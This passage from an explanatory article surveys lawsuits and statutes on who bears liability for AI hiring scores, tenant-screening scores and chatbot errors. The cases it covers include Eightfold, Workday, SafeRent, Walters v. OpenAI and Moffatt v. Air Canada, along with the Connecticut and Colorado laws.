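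Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, whose software ranks candidates for large employers, in a California court in January 2026, seeking to bring hiring scores under the same Act. ZwillGen's *Plaintiffs Allege AI Hiring Tools Violate FCRA* (2026) explains that their case depends on treating Eightfold's "Match Score" as a consumer report. They allege that Eightfold compiled social media profiles, location data and online activity without telling applicants or letting them correct mistakes. They also allege that Eightfold holds data on more than a billion workers, according to Bloomberg Government.

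Eightfold moved to dismiss the case in April, arguing that it isn't a reporting agency because it makes software that employers use internally to analyse information that applicants themselves provide (MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026)). The dispute is therefore about where the data come from. Software that only compares a CV with a job description looks more like a tool the employer owns, but if Eightfold adds information it has gathered elsewhere, it looks more like a credit bureau. The case had moved to federal court by late April and was still at an early stage, according to Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In October, Mills still described the question as open.

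If the plaintiffs win, applicants will be able to see and dispute their scores even if they can't show discrimination. Vendors could respond by gathering less outside data, which would remove some errors but also some useful information.

### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through employers that used Workday's hiring software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 in the morning, less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in 2023 under federal laws that forbid discrimination by employers and their agents, and Workday replied that it was neither an employer nor an employer's agent.

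Karasik, Maatman and Schaller's *California Federal Court Denies Motion To Dismiss Artificial Intelligence Employment Discrimination Lawsuit* describes Judge Rita Lin's July 2024 order letting much of the case proceed. Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent if employers had handed it a task they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. Otherwise, she reasoned, if a vendor secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges, the employers would not have intended to discriminate, and the vendor, which did, would be out of reach. The CJEU had worried about a similar gap between the company that makes a score and the one that uses it.

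Lin was ruling on allegations, which a judge must assume to be true at that stage. In June 2026 she also allowed claims under California law to continue. According to Mills, Lin held that the law could apply to jobs outside the state if the discrimination came from Workday's operations in California.

Workday now argues that the score was advisory, calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" in papers filed on 10 November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age-discrimination part of the case, and the plaintiffs want further nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday says that recruiters at each employer chose whom to reject, so a court would have to decide job by job whether Workday acted as an agent.

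This argument could end the collective case even if some employers followed the software blindly. The judge in the Cheyne case refused to let investors sue as a class for a similar reason. Few rejected applicants could afford to bring a discrimination case alone.

Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. It adds that 112 employers had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, yet applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. If that holds up, it is a serious problem for the plaintiffs, since the features may have made little difference. But the comparison rests on applicants' declarations, which don't show how the same people would have fared without the software. Applicants also have no direct way to find out whether they were scored. Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027.

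A tenant-screening case got further. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts who had a government housing voucher, applied for a flat in 2021. SafeRent Solutions gave her a score below the landlord's minimum, and the management company turned her down. She offered references covering many years of paid rent, but the company told her it did not accept appeals and could not override the result. The plaintiffs argued that the score disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants because it relied on credit history and ignored the voucher, which would have covered most of her rent.

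SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions, but in 2023 a federal judge allowed the housing discrimination claims to proceed. In November 2024, a court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million. SafeRent didn't admit wrongdoing, but it agreed that for five years it would not give scores or recommendations on applicants with vouchers unless an outside expert had validated the model for that group. This limit on the product is a stronger remedy than a new disclaimer.

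In a similar dispute, CoreLogic's software reported a disqualifying criminal record to a Connecticut landlord for a disabled man whose mother wanted him to move in with her. In 2023, after a trial, another federal judge held that CoreLogic had not broken housing discrimination law, because the landlord had chosen the settings and kept control of the decision. The judge did find that CoreLogic had broken the Fair Credit Reporting Act in dealing with the mother's request for her son's file. The results suggest that a vendor has a better defence when it applies criteria its customers chose than when it designs the score and recommends a result.

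### Disclaimers on AI output in court

These cases concern scores about people who never saw a disclaimer. Courts have ruled more directly on warnings in cases about chatbots.

In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT falsely wrote that Mark Walters, a Georgia radio host, was accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. Riehl soon found that this was untrue and published nothing, but Walters sued OpenAI for defamation. In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. The judge found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the text as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about mistakes and partly because ChatGPT had earlier replied that it couldn't open the document. The judge also found no evidence of negligence or actual malice, and no harm to Walters that could justify damages, so OpenAI would probably have won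 without the warnings.

Jake Moffatt won a much smaller case in Canada. After his grandmother died, he asked Air Canada's website chatbot about bereavement fares. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot answered that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy and refused to pay. It argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission".

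The airline also pointed out that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should know that one part of a company's website was reliable and another wasn't. In February 2024 it found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. A small-claims tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning resembles the Australian judges' view that council officers didn't have to check S&P's rating.

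The outcomes differed mainly because of what the reader believed. Riehl had clear warnings and doubted the answer, while Moffatt had no warning that the airline's own chatbot might be wrong and spent money because of its answer. Neither case closely matches a hiring score, where the recruiter reads the warning and the applicant is harmed. Defamation depends on how a reader understands a statement, so a warning to the reader can defeat a claim by the person the statement describes, but discrimination depends on how an employer or its agent treated the applicant, which a warning to the recruiter doesn't change.

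A warning can also fail because users never properly saw it. Bot Mutiny reports that a federal judge refused to enforce an arbitration clause against a customer of Grok, xAI's chatbot, because the sign-up page's notice of the terms of service was not reasonably conspicuous. The case concerned a subscription dispute, not a wrong answer, but vendors often put liability limits in the same terms, so a court that rejects the notice for one clause may reject it for the others.

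Some states now restrict these defences by statute. Since 1 October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). In Colorado, a court hearing a discrimination claim must divide liability between vendor and employer according to fault. Davis Wright Tremaine adds that vendor and employer can't use a contract to shift liability for breaking the state's discrimination law, so the usual indemnity clauses are void in such cases.

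But the Colorado statute also gives some labels new legal force. A vendor is generally not liable when an employer uses its system outside the intended or documented use. A vendor that documents its score as "advisory only" could therefore argue that an employer like Anna's, which rejects people without reading their applications, had misused it. The statute excludes a general chatbot if the vendor's acceptable use policy forbids using its output in important decisions and nobody has marketed, configured or intended it for such decisions. An employer that configures a chatbot to score CVs would therefore probably fall under the law, even if the chatbot's maker had prohibited that use.
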